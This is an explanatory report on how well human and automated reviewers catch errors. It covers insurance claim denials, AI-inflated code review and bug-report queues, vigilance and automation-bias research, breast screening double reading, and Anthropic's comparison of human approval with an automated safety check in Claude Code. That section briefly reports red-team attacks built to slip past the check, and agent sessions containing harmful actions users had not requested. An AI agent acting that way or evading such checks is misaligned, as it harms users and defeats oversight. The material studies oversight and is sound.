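Cigna called the story a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx covers only about 50 cheap tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it handles automatically, and uses simple code matching without any AI. The review happens after patients have had the treatment, and their doctors can appeal or resubmit a claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna also said that mismatched claims go to a doctor for individual review in groups of no more than 50.

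Much of this may be true, and a good list of codes could lead to the right decision nearly every time. But the 94% excludes the claims that reached a doctor, which are the ones that matter here, and Cigna's list of facts about the system gives no other figure for the time per claim. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so any accuracy in the denials came from the software. The doctors only signed them, although many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

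More time would not have corrected every mistake. ProPublica describes a man whose claim for a vitamin D test was denied by Cigna as medically unnecessary, even though the test confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

### What happens when AI makes output cheap

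AI can lengthen a queue quickly by making items easier to produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 to 44.

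| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without commenting. This is roughly what the capacity condition predicts when people have a fixed amount of attention.

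Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and neither did the rate at which they fixed bugs soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the old human reviews had never caught much. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert, and that reverts are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The result also comes from a single company that is unusually keen on AI.

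Open-source projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests a quarter in public AI repositories. Human review generally became less common as signs of AI use increased, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per line even on changes with no sign of AI. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, typically by eight percentage points, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The gap may therefore depend more on who submits the changes than on whether they used AI to write them.

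Giving reviewers AI tools doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that those who used AI for reviewing had escaped the difficulty of keeping up. Some may have adopted AI because they were already overloaded, so the survey can't show whether the tools helped.

Companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws have less control over their queues. AI has made it easier both to find real flaws and to write convincing reports of imaginary ones. Microsoft now receives about 10,000 reports a month, ten times as many as before, according to a conference talk described in *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026). An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%.

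The share of reports that lead nowhere has fallen to 24%, but Microsoft's engineers spend at least 2,400 hours a month on them, enough to occupy 16 people full time. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports, even a 42% share would have taken only 420 hours.

Ellis, who helped build the review queues at the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, says the principle was never to dismiss a real flaw, so a skilled person reviewed every plausible report. He still thinks the principle is right, since a false alarm takes an hour to review and a missed flaw may do far more harm, but it relied on plausible false reports being rare.

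Hiring more reviewers may only postpone overload if submissions keep growing. Naito calculates that when the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate and that review capacity doesn't keep pace. If better tools let reviewers speed up just as fast, they never fall behind. The insurer is also less exposed to this growth than Microsoft, because the number of claims depends mostly on how many customers it has. An organisation that accepts submissions from anyone may eventually have to limit them.

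### Numbers to collect before launch

An organisation can collect nearly everything it needs for these calculations before a system goes live. The insurer, for example, could fill in a table like this one.

| What to measure | How to measure it | Insurer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | Run the system silently for a month and count the flags | 10,890 a month |
| Peak | Run it on the claims from the busiest month of recent years | 16,335 a month |
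| Minutes for a real check | Time experienced reviewers on a random sample of flags, with no queue behind them | 10 |
| Hours per reviewer | Count working hours after leave, meetings and training | 150 a month |

The minutes per item are the easiest figure to get wrong. Managers often take them from the current team's records, which will be too low if the team is already rushing. The sample of timed reviews should include real frauds, which may take much longer to confirm than honest claims take to clear, and the times should include appeals and corrections. The insurer also needs to know whether reviewers find the frauds in 10 minutes, since people can look for a long time and still miss a rare error.

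Finally, there needs to be a backlog rule for items that reviewers can't reach. If the insurer holds every flagged claim until somebody clears it, three careful reviewers would leave about 8,200 more claims waiting each month, about 7,500 of them honest. If it pays unreviewed claims on schedule, it will pay the fraudulent ones too. It could pay small claims without review once the backlog exceeds two weeks' work, and bring in extra staff for the large ones. He et al. similarly advise software companies to decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and to track code that nobody has read. The insurer should record claims paid under such a rule as unreviewed, without a reviewer's name.

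## Estimating how many errors reviewers catch

A reviewer with enough time can still miss errors. The reviewer is in effect a second test, with their own sensitivity (catch rate) and false positive rate, and a buyer needs both figures to work out what gets through review. In experiments, reviewers' sensitivity has ranged from under 14% to over 90%. It tends to be lower when errors are rare, when attention declines over a session, and when people trust the machine.

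### Ability and willingness

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two reasons for missing an error. A reviewer may be unable to tell wrong items from right ones, or may suspect an error but want to be surer before calling the item wrong. The theory uses the same pair of bell curves as the polygraph calculation, but here they show how wrong each item looks to the reviewer. Ability is the distance between the curves, and willingness is the threshold at which the reviewer objects.

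*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both error rates. The researchers asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then showed the participants an AI system's scores, some of which they had secretly changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores.

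In the bell-curve model, those two rates imply that the mean scores of wrong and right outputs are 1.13 standard deviations apart. This gives an AUC of 0.79, close to the 0.77 that Dong and colleagues measured. In the table, reviewers with the same ability check the company's 10,000 weekly drafts, of which 200 are wrong, and only their willingness to object varies.

| Right drafts rejected | Wrong drafts caught |
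|---|---|
| 1% (98 drafts) | 12% (23 drafts) |
| 10% (980 drafts) | 44% (88 drafts) |
| 30% (2,940 drafts) | 73% (146 drafts) |

A manager who tells reviewers to be stricter moves them down this table, where they catch more errors but also cause more needless rewrites. To catch more errors without raising more false alarms, reviewers must be better at telling errors from correct work. Training, more time or errors that are easier to see may help. The experts also caught a greater share of the larger planted errors, finding 29% of those of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four.

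The experts worked in fairly favourable conditions. The researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong and had changed more than a quarter of the scores they saw, so errors were common. But teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts often disagreed, which makes a wrong score harder to recognise.

The planted errors had little effect because the experts had already written down their own scores and seldom changed them, whether the AI was right or wrong. Someone who approves drafts has no earlier answer of their own to rely on.

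### Rare errors

Rarity first affects how willing reviewers are to flag a draft. As with the polygraph, the threshold that produces the fewest total mistakes catches almost nothing when targets are rare. For a reviewer with the experts' ability, that threshold would catch 71% of the errors if half of the drafts were wrong, but only 0.2% if 1 draft in 50 were wrong. Using it makes little sense when a missed error does far more harm than a needless rewrite. Real people don't go nearly that far, but they do become less willing to flag targets when targets are rare.

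People searching for targets tend to miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools, roughly as a baggage screener searches for weapons. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

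Even trained screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. Wolfe's team later tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners, who searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of bags held a threat, and the screeners received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags held a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. The fifth block was like the first three. The screeners caught a larger share of threats in the fourth block than in the first three. Some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when they were also more willing to report a threat.

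The same happens with experienced doctors. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, mammogram readers missed 30% of cancers in clinical practice and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that drivers are also less likely to notice hazards when hazards become rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

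Much of the change is in how willing people are to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which people caught fewer targets when targets were rare, but also raised fewer false alarms. They also answered "nothing there" sooner, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at fewer of the objects in each picture. So when targets are rare, people stop searching earlier as well as requiring more evidence, and making them more suspicious would not help them catch a target they never looked at.

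Attempts to raise the catch rate support this account. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised the catch rate, and they also raised false alarms, as we would expect if searchers had become more willing to report a target.

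How often people miss a target seems to depend on how rare that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players had a 92% detection rate for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only a 27% detection rate for the 30 rarest, each of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The company's reviewers might therefore become good at finding wrong refund amounts, which turn up every day, and still approve the one reply a month that contains another customer's address. Missing that reply would barely change their average catch rate.

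Rarity can occasionally have the opposite effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts these findings with experiments in which people broaden a category as clear examples become rarer, and examines whether feedback explains the difference. Reviewers who judge something vague, such as whether a reply sounds rude, may become stricter as the drafts improve, though this is less likely with clear-cut errors such as a wrong account number.

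### Attention over a session

Psychologists have studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, since the 1940s. In typical laboratory tasks, people start to miss more signals after about 15 minutes. European rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites an airport security expert who said the limit probably comes from vigilance research and not from studies of baggage screening.

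Buser and colleagues tested the usual 20-minute limit at an international airport for four months, letting 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the limit. To measure how many threats screeners catch, airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons and other forbidden items into X-rays of real bags. In this study, the software added them to about 2% of the images, the same as the share of the company's drafts that were wrong.

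Over the longer sessions, the catch rate fell when the flow of bags was heavy but held steady when the flow was light or average. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of the inserted items at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

The screeners in the four-month study could stop whenever they felt tired, and their average session lasted 35 minutes, so the results from late in a session come disproportionately from people who still felt alert. They also learned immediately whether they had caught or missed an inserted item, whereas most people who approve AI drafts never find out what they missed.

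Researchers disagree about why attention declines. Concentration may use up a limited resource, or monotony may let the mind drift. Buser and colleagues favour another theory, that people change how they work to save effort. Their screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, which looks more like a drop in willingness and thoroughness than a loss of ability.

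High catch rates on inserted images may also overstate how well screeners catch real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a news report that baggage screeners had a 95% miss rate in undercover tests at US airports. Undercover testers try to get a weapon through, whereas the software inserts pictures from a library. Errors planted in a review queue may likewise be easier to find than those an AI system makes itself.

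Rarity may cause misses partly by causing inattention, since long runs of harmless items are boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among letter Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering explained most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

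Mind wandering also produced more false alarms, so it reduces the ability to tell targets from non-targets, and a stricter threshold would not make up for that. But the link between mind wandering and rare targets is less secure than the paper's title suggests. Nine tenths of the displays in the low-prevalence group had no target, and on those displays the group did not clearly mind-wander more than the other group. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect.

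### Trust in the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Some deference is sensible, because a draft from a system that is right 98% of the time is probably right. Deference becomes a bias when people give up a correct judgment they would have reached alone.

Dratsch and colleagues measured how often this happens among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls their study the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

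| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers could rate about four in five mammograms correctly, but they did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used no real AI system, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a product hospitals would be likely to buy. It isn't obvious which way that biases the result. More frequent errors should have made the radiologists warier, but the first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged them to relax.

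Experience helped in one experiment, but it is hard to say how much protection it gives in general. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, some of which had false AI findings of an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false findings unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

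The harm from trusting the machine depends on the queue. In an approval queue, the rarity of bad drafts and trust in the machine both make reviewers more likely to approve a bad one. In the insurer's flag queue, the rarity of real fraud and trust in the machine have opposite effects. Reviewers who have learned that 11 flags in 12 are false may dismiss a real fraud, while reviewers who trust the machine may confirm a flag against an honest customer.

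People's beliefs about the error rate also matter, and an accuracy figure can change them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose belief an experimenter can control exactly. The reviewer checked short AI-written briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes, and was worthwhile only if the chance of an error was above 4.5%.

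Lijo gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which (30%) contained an error. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no errors through. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 9 of the 12 briefs with errors reached the client. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

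The reviewer had not lost any ability, since it corrected the brief whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error. It had made a reasonable calculation from a false number. The experiment used one model with its costs written into the prompt, and Lijo points out that it provides no direct evidence about people. But many companies use AI models to check other models' work, and a supplier's claim of "98% accurate" implies a 2% error rate, which is below this reviewer's break-even point. If the supplier measured the 98% on easier cases than the buyer's, the figure could lead a reviewing model to stop checking where checking is most needed.

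### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The largest recent test of an approval queue comes from Anthropic. Its Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer, and it traditionally asked permission before many kinds of action. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode another AI system checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, so the user sees far fewer requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared this check with human approval.

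A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it presented as a coding study, which took place in a dedicated test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The experimenters also put the same commands through the automated check.

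| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Requiring both the testers and the automated check to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so they did worse on the commands where their review could have made a difference. A person who saw only the doubtful commands might do better, because they would have fewer to review and a larger share would be dangerous.

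With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points, but it is much less certain whether the figure applies to other reviewers. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may well have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved in a test environment could do harm. Stakes affect this kind of search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people detect rare targets better when rewards are unequal, although how often a target appears matters more than the reward. Developers working on their own projects would probably stop more than 13.6%.

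The experiment also can't separate the three causes, because by the fiftieth request a tester was more tired, had seen a longer run of harmless commands and had more reason to trust Claude. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through fastest, in which case part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than the effects of a long session.

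Anthropic was defending a product change scheduled for the following week, and the comparison omits the check's false positive rate, which would matter to a buyer. The 89% is a sensitivity, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers' false positive rate is missing too. Users reject about 3% of permission requests in ordinary work, so a few of the 143 testers may have stopped the right command by luck.

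Other evidence in the announcement supports the same conclusion, but it has weaknesses too. The safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks designed to get past the automated check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been working on different things, and an AI model did the grading.

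These doubts would have to be very large to reverse the ranking, because the automated check stopped more than six times as many commands. They matter more to someone who wants to use the 13.6% as a general catch rate. It seems a fair guess for quick, repetitive approvals late in the afternoon, but a poor one for someone carefully checking one important decision. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

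### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

A company could try paying reviewers to read more carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI gets better. A manager usually can't see whether a reviewer has really read a draft, and only finds out about an error if it causes trouble later.

A simplified version of the argument shows how fast the cost can rise. Suppose that reading a draft properly catches any error, and that a reviewer would need $0.50 to make the effort worthwhile. The company pays a bonus for each approved draft unless an error comes to light. A reviewer who skips the reading saves $0.50 of effort and loses the bonus only if the draft is wrong. The bonus therefore has to satisfy:

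Bonus ≥ cost of effort ÷ error rate

The bonus has to be $25 a draft at an error rate of 1 in 50, and $250 a draft at 1 in 500. For 10,000 drafts, the company would pay $250,000 to stop 200 errors at the higher rate, or $1,250 per error. At the lower rate, it would pay $2.5 million to stop 20 errors, or $125,000 per error, which is a hundred times as much.

No company would pay that. A $25 reward for each error caught would be cheaper, at $5,000 a week with the higher error rate, because the company would pay it 200 times instead of 10,000. Reviewers would then have a reason to reject good drafts, so somebody would have to confirm each error. Many people also check carefully out of professional pride or fear of dismissal. But a reviewer who skips checking a draft from a very good system still almost always gets away with it.

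Lijo reaches a related conclusion about a reviewer who needs no incentive and knows the true error rate. Like the reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model, this reviewer checks until the remaining risk is no longer worth the time. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, correcting it takes ten, and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. The reviewer should stop when the remaining risk has fallen to about 0.85%.

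| Drafts that are wrong | Best checking time per draft | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

Over most of this range, a better AI system saves time without reducing the errors that reach customers. A buyer who pairs a more accurate model with the same reviewers may not see fewer mistakes, because the reviewers may reasonably respond to the improvement by working faster.

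Underestimating the error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. If more than about 8.5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors take so long to deal with later that the net loss is 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume it is high.

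Fewer wrong drafts can go out even when reviewers become less vigilant, if the AI improves enough. If the company's drafts improved from 98% to 99.5% right and the catch rate fell from 44% to 14%, 43 wrong drafts would go out each week, down from 112. But if better AI also led the company to send far more replies, the gain could disappear. At 40,000 drafts a week, 172 wrong ones would go out. Naito makes this point about settings where mistakes are very costly, arguing that the number of serious failures is what matters, and that it rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls.

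### The reviewer's part in the two examples

The insurer's three reviewers have 2.5 minutes for each of 10,890 flags. Suppose that, at this pace, they correctly confirm 80% of the real frauds and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest claims as fraud.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 720 | about 500 |
| Dismissed | 180 | about 9,490 |

Even rushed reviewers greatly improve the result, since about 59% of the claims they confirm are fraudulent, compared with 8.3% of the claims the system flags. Together, the system and its reviewers are now 99.92% accurate, slightly better than the 99.9% a program would score by flagging nothing. They still miss 280 of the 1,000 frauds, 100 because the system never flagged them and 180 because a reviewer dismissed them. The insurer also wrongly treats about 500 honest customers as fraudsters every month.

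The share of confirmed claims that are fraudulent depends on the reviewers' false positive rate. If they confirmed 10% of honest claims as fraud instead of 5%, that share would fall from 59% to 42%. Raising their catch rate from 80% to 90% would only increase it from 59% to 62%.

The insurer could also let its reviewers spend the full 10 minutes on the 2,700 highest-scoring flags, which would include about 760 frauds. If careful reviewers confirmed 95% of those frauds and wrongly confirmed 1% of the honest claims, they would catch about 722 frauds, the same number as when they rushed, and wrongly accuse about 19 customers instead of 500. The insurer would have to measure these rates before relying on them, but the comparison suggests how much harm rushing might do even when the number of frauds caught looks fine.

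The results for the customer replies depend on the catch rate. The table uses three rates, roughly those of the Claude Code testers, the teaching experts, and airport screeners checking for inserted images. It assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch.

| Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors sent to customers | Replies sent that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 28 | 172 | 98.3% |
| 44% | 88 | 112 | 98.9% |
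| 90% | 180 | 20 | 99.8% |

In all three cases, the supplier could truthfully say that the drafts are 98% accurate and that a person checks each one. The cases are also hard to tell apart from the last column, although customers receive more than eight times as many wrong replies in the top row as in the bottom one. At two minutes a draft, the company pays for 333 hours of reviewing a week. That is under two hours for each error caught at a catch rate of 90%, and about 12 hours at 14%.

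## How cancer screening programmes organise review

The company that sends 10,000 replies a week would struggle to find out whether its reviewers catch 14% of the errors or 90%. Breast screening programmes can measure something close to their own catch rate. Their staff check mammograms (breast X-rays) for a cancer that roughly one woman in 80 has or will develop before her next appointment. A cancer they miss usually comes to light later, and the programme can then go back to the old X-ray.

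### One round of screening for 1,000 women

Breast Test Wales invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. If the mammogram looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman to a clinic for more X-rays, an examination and an ultrasound scan, followed by a biopsy if doubt remains. Public Health Wales' *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24* (2026) covers 133,339 women. The table gives the report's figures per 1,000 women and adds the rate of missed cancers from England, which screens on the same schedule.

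| What happens | Women per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|
| The programme recalls them | 36 |
| They have a needle biopsy | 18 |
| The clinic finds cancer | 10 |
| The recall turns out to be a false alarm | 26 |
| They get a clear result, but doctors diagnose cancer within three years (England) | 3 |

About 27% of recalls in the Welsh programme lead to a cancer diagnosis, while only 8.3% of the insurer's flags are right. The share in England was similar in 2023–24, at 24%, when its programme recalled 68,664 women and found 16,677 cancers, according to NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025). The Welsh programme is about 97% accurate by the measure that salespeople like to quote, but telling every woman that she was clear would be almost 99% accurate.

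Doctors call the cancers in the last row interval cancers, and not all of them are mistakes. According to the English guidance on reviewing them, *Breast screening* (2024), about 80% were not visible on the earlier mammogram, another 13% showed signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and most readers would have spotted the remaining 7%. If every interval cancer counts as a miss, screening has a sensitivity of about 77%, which reflects the limits of mammography as well as readers' mistakes. If only the last 7% count, sensitivity is 98%, which reflects how rarely readers overlook a cancer that most of their colleagues would have seen.

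A woman who attends from the age of 50 has four mammograms in ten years. In Wales, about 4.2% of first mammograms and 2.1% of later ones lead to a false alarm. (The rate is higher the first time because readers have no earlier image for comparison.) If each false alarm is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in ten years is:

1 − 0.958 × 0.979³ = 0.10

So about one woman in ten has a false alarm, or slightly fewer if some women have several. The same calculation gives 13% with English figures from 2012–2014, and about 60% for ten annual screens in the United States, where 9.3% of women had a false alarm in each round. The US estimate is probably too high, because false alarms tend to recur in the same women, but annual screening with a lower threshold for recall clearly produces far more of them.

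### A more accurate second test

The programme can tolerate 26 false alarms for every 10 cancers mainly because it has a good way to resolve them. About half of the women whom Breast Test Wales recalls go home without a biopsy. The chance of cancer is about 1% among all the women screened, 27% among those recalled and about 55% among those who have a needle biopsy, so the most invasive test is used on the women most likely to need it.

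Very few false alarms lead to surgery. Only 41 of the 133,339 women needed an open surgical biopsy. The English *NHS breast screening programme screening standards* limit open biopsies that find no cancer to fewer than 1.5 per 1,000 first screens and 1 per 1,000 later ones. They also require clinics to offer at least 95% of recalled women an appointment within three weeks of the mammogram. Investigators who follow up a failed polygraph have no test comparable to a biopsy.

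The second test also lets readers recall women on fairly weak evidence. A reader who had to send every suspicious case straight to surgery would need much stronger evidence, and would miss more cancers. The clinic still clears some women who turn out to have cancer. English services review each such case, and their audits have found that most of the original assessments were adequate.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

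In the UK, two people read every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman, a third reader or a small group decides. Studies that count what each reader adds provide the best evidence for the second reader. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers of 99,013 mammograms recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers, who did not know the first readers' decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers.

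The second reader found 13% more cancers but raised 6.5 false alarms for each extra one, compared with 3.8 per cancer for the first reader. At the English average of 69 seconds per woman, the second readings would have taken about 23 hours for each extra cancer. A health service may gladly spend that time to find a cancer, but a company would be unlikely to spend it correcting a clumsy sentence in an email.

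Two readers are most useful when they judge the images separately, but at many English centres the second reader can look up the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data from 46 centres and found that second readers who could see a decision to recall were more likely to agree with it. When they agree, the case does not go to arbitration. Someone who approves an AI draft is in much the same position, since the AI's answer is already on the screen.

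Arbitration concentrates effort on the doubtful cases. At the 46 centres, the readers disagreed about roughly 35 women in every 1,000, and arbitrators reviewed those women's mammograms. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall, to reduce false alarms. The evidence for arbitration is less direct than that for a second reader, because all 46 centres used arbitration and there was no comparison group without it.

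### Reading volumes and recall limits

Readers in England must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. The evidence for such minimums is observational. Diana Buist and colleagues found in 2011 that American radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms, with similar sensitivity. But busy readers may differ from others in training or talent, so the comparison doesn't show that extra practice would improve a particular reader or that 5,000 is the right minimum.

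A minimum volume also makes it possible to measure each reader's performance. A group of 5,000 women will have about 64 cancers, including interval cancers, which is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 77% to within about ten percentage points. A reader of 500 mammograms would see about six cancers, and catching or missing one of them would change the estimate by 16 points. Many people who review AI output for an hour a week probably see too few errors for anyone to tell whether they are good at catching them.

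Programmes also limit recalls. In England a service should recall fewer than 9% of women at their first screen and fewer than 4% at later ones. *Breast screening supporting information* (2026) describes how officials lowered these limits from 10% and 7%, using the spread of services' results between 2016 and 2019. Because the limits come from past results rather than a calculation of the best recall rate, they identify services that recall unusually many women.

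A limit on recalls can also do harm if services meet it by ignoring faint signs of cancer. *Fewer recalls associated with higher rates of interval breast cancers*, from ecancer, reports on a study by Burnside, Duffy and colleagues of 5.1 million screening episodes in the UK. Services that recalled fewer women had more interval cancers, roughly one more for every 80 recalls avoided. On average, about one in four recalls finds a cancer, which is a much higher rate, but some women might still accept 80 false alarms to have one cancer found sooner. The services may also have differed in other ways, so the figure is only a guide to what would happen if one of them changed its threshold.

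English officials look at several measures together. At least 24% of the women a service recalls after a later screen should turn out to have cancer. The supporting guidance also treats a very high share as a warning sign, because the service may be recalling only the obvious cases.

It is hard to judge a change in the recall rate when it happens. In Wales, the share of women recalled fell from 4.8% to 3.6% between 2021–22 and 2023–24, and the number of cancers found fell from 10.4 to 9.8 per 1,000. Readers may have become slightly too reluctant to recall women. The fall in cancers found may also reflect the programme catching up after the pandemic, because women who had waited longer for a mammogram had had more time to develop cancer. The number of interval cancers over the following three years should help show whether readers recalled too few women.

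### Going back to the missed cases

When a woman develops an interval cancer, at least two reviewers independently examine her earlier mammogram. They record anything suspicious before they see the images from her diagnosis, because it is easy to find a faint shadow once you know where the tumour was. Some hindsight bias remains, since the reviewers know that she had cancer. If they all agree that the cancer was obvious on that mammogram, the service must record a safety incident and follow its legal duty to be open with the patient.

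According to the English guidance, these reviews help readers spot small cancers. That is plausible, though the claim rests more on experience than on trials. The case for the follow-up itself is stronger. Without it, nobody could estimate sensitivity, because a programme with records of only the cancers it had found would seem to catch 100% of them.

Even this record has gaps. In data from the 46 English centres, about 2 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, compared with 3 per 1,000 in the national guidance. The researchers acknowledge that some diagnoses may never have reached the screening centres. Some women also move abroad, so the recorded catch rate may be too high.

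### The CO-OPS trial of reading order

Readers usually review mammograms in batches of about 35 women. If attention fades towards the end of a batch and both readers follow the same order, both will be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms. The CO-OPS trial tested a simple remedy, in which the second reader went through the batch in reverse order.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, which covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. A computer randomly chose the order for each batch just before a reader opened it. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the detection rate.

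| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

The change made no detectable difference in the trial. The trial included enough women to rule out a benefit as large as the researchers had hoped for, since the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.04 points.

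Individual readers found as many cancers at the end of a batch as at the start, so by that measure there was no fading attention to correct. They recalled fewer women as they went on, from 6.4% for the first woman in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth, so they raised fewer false alarms.

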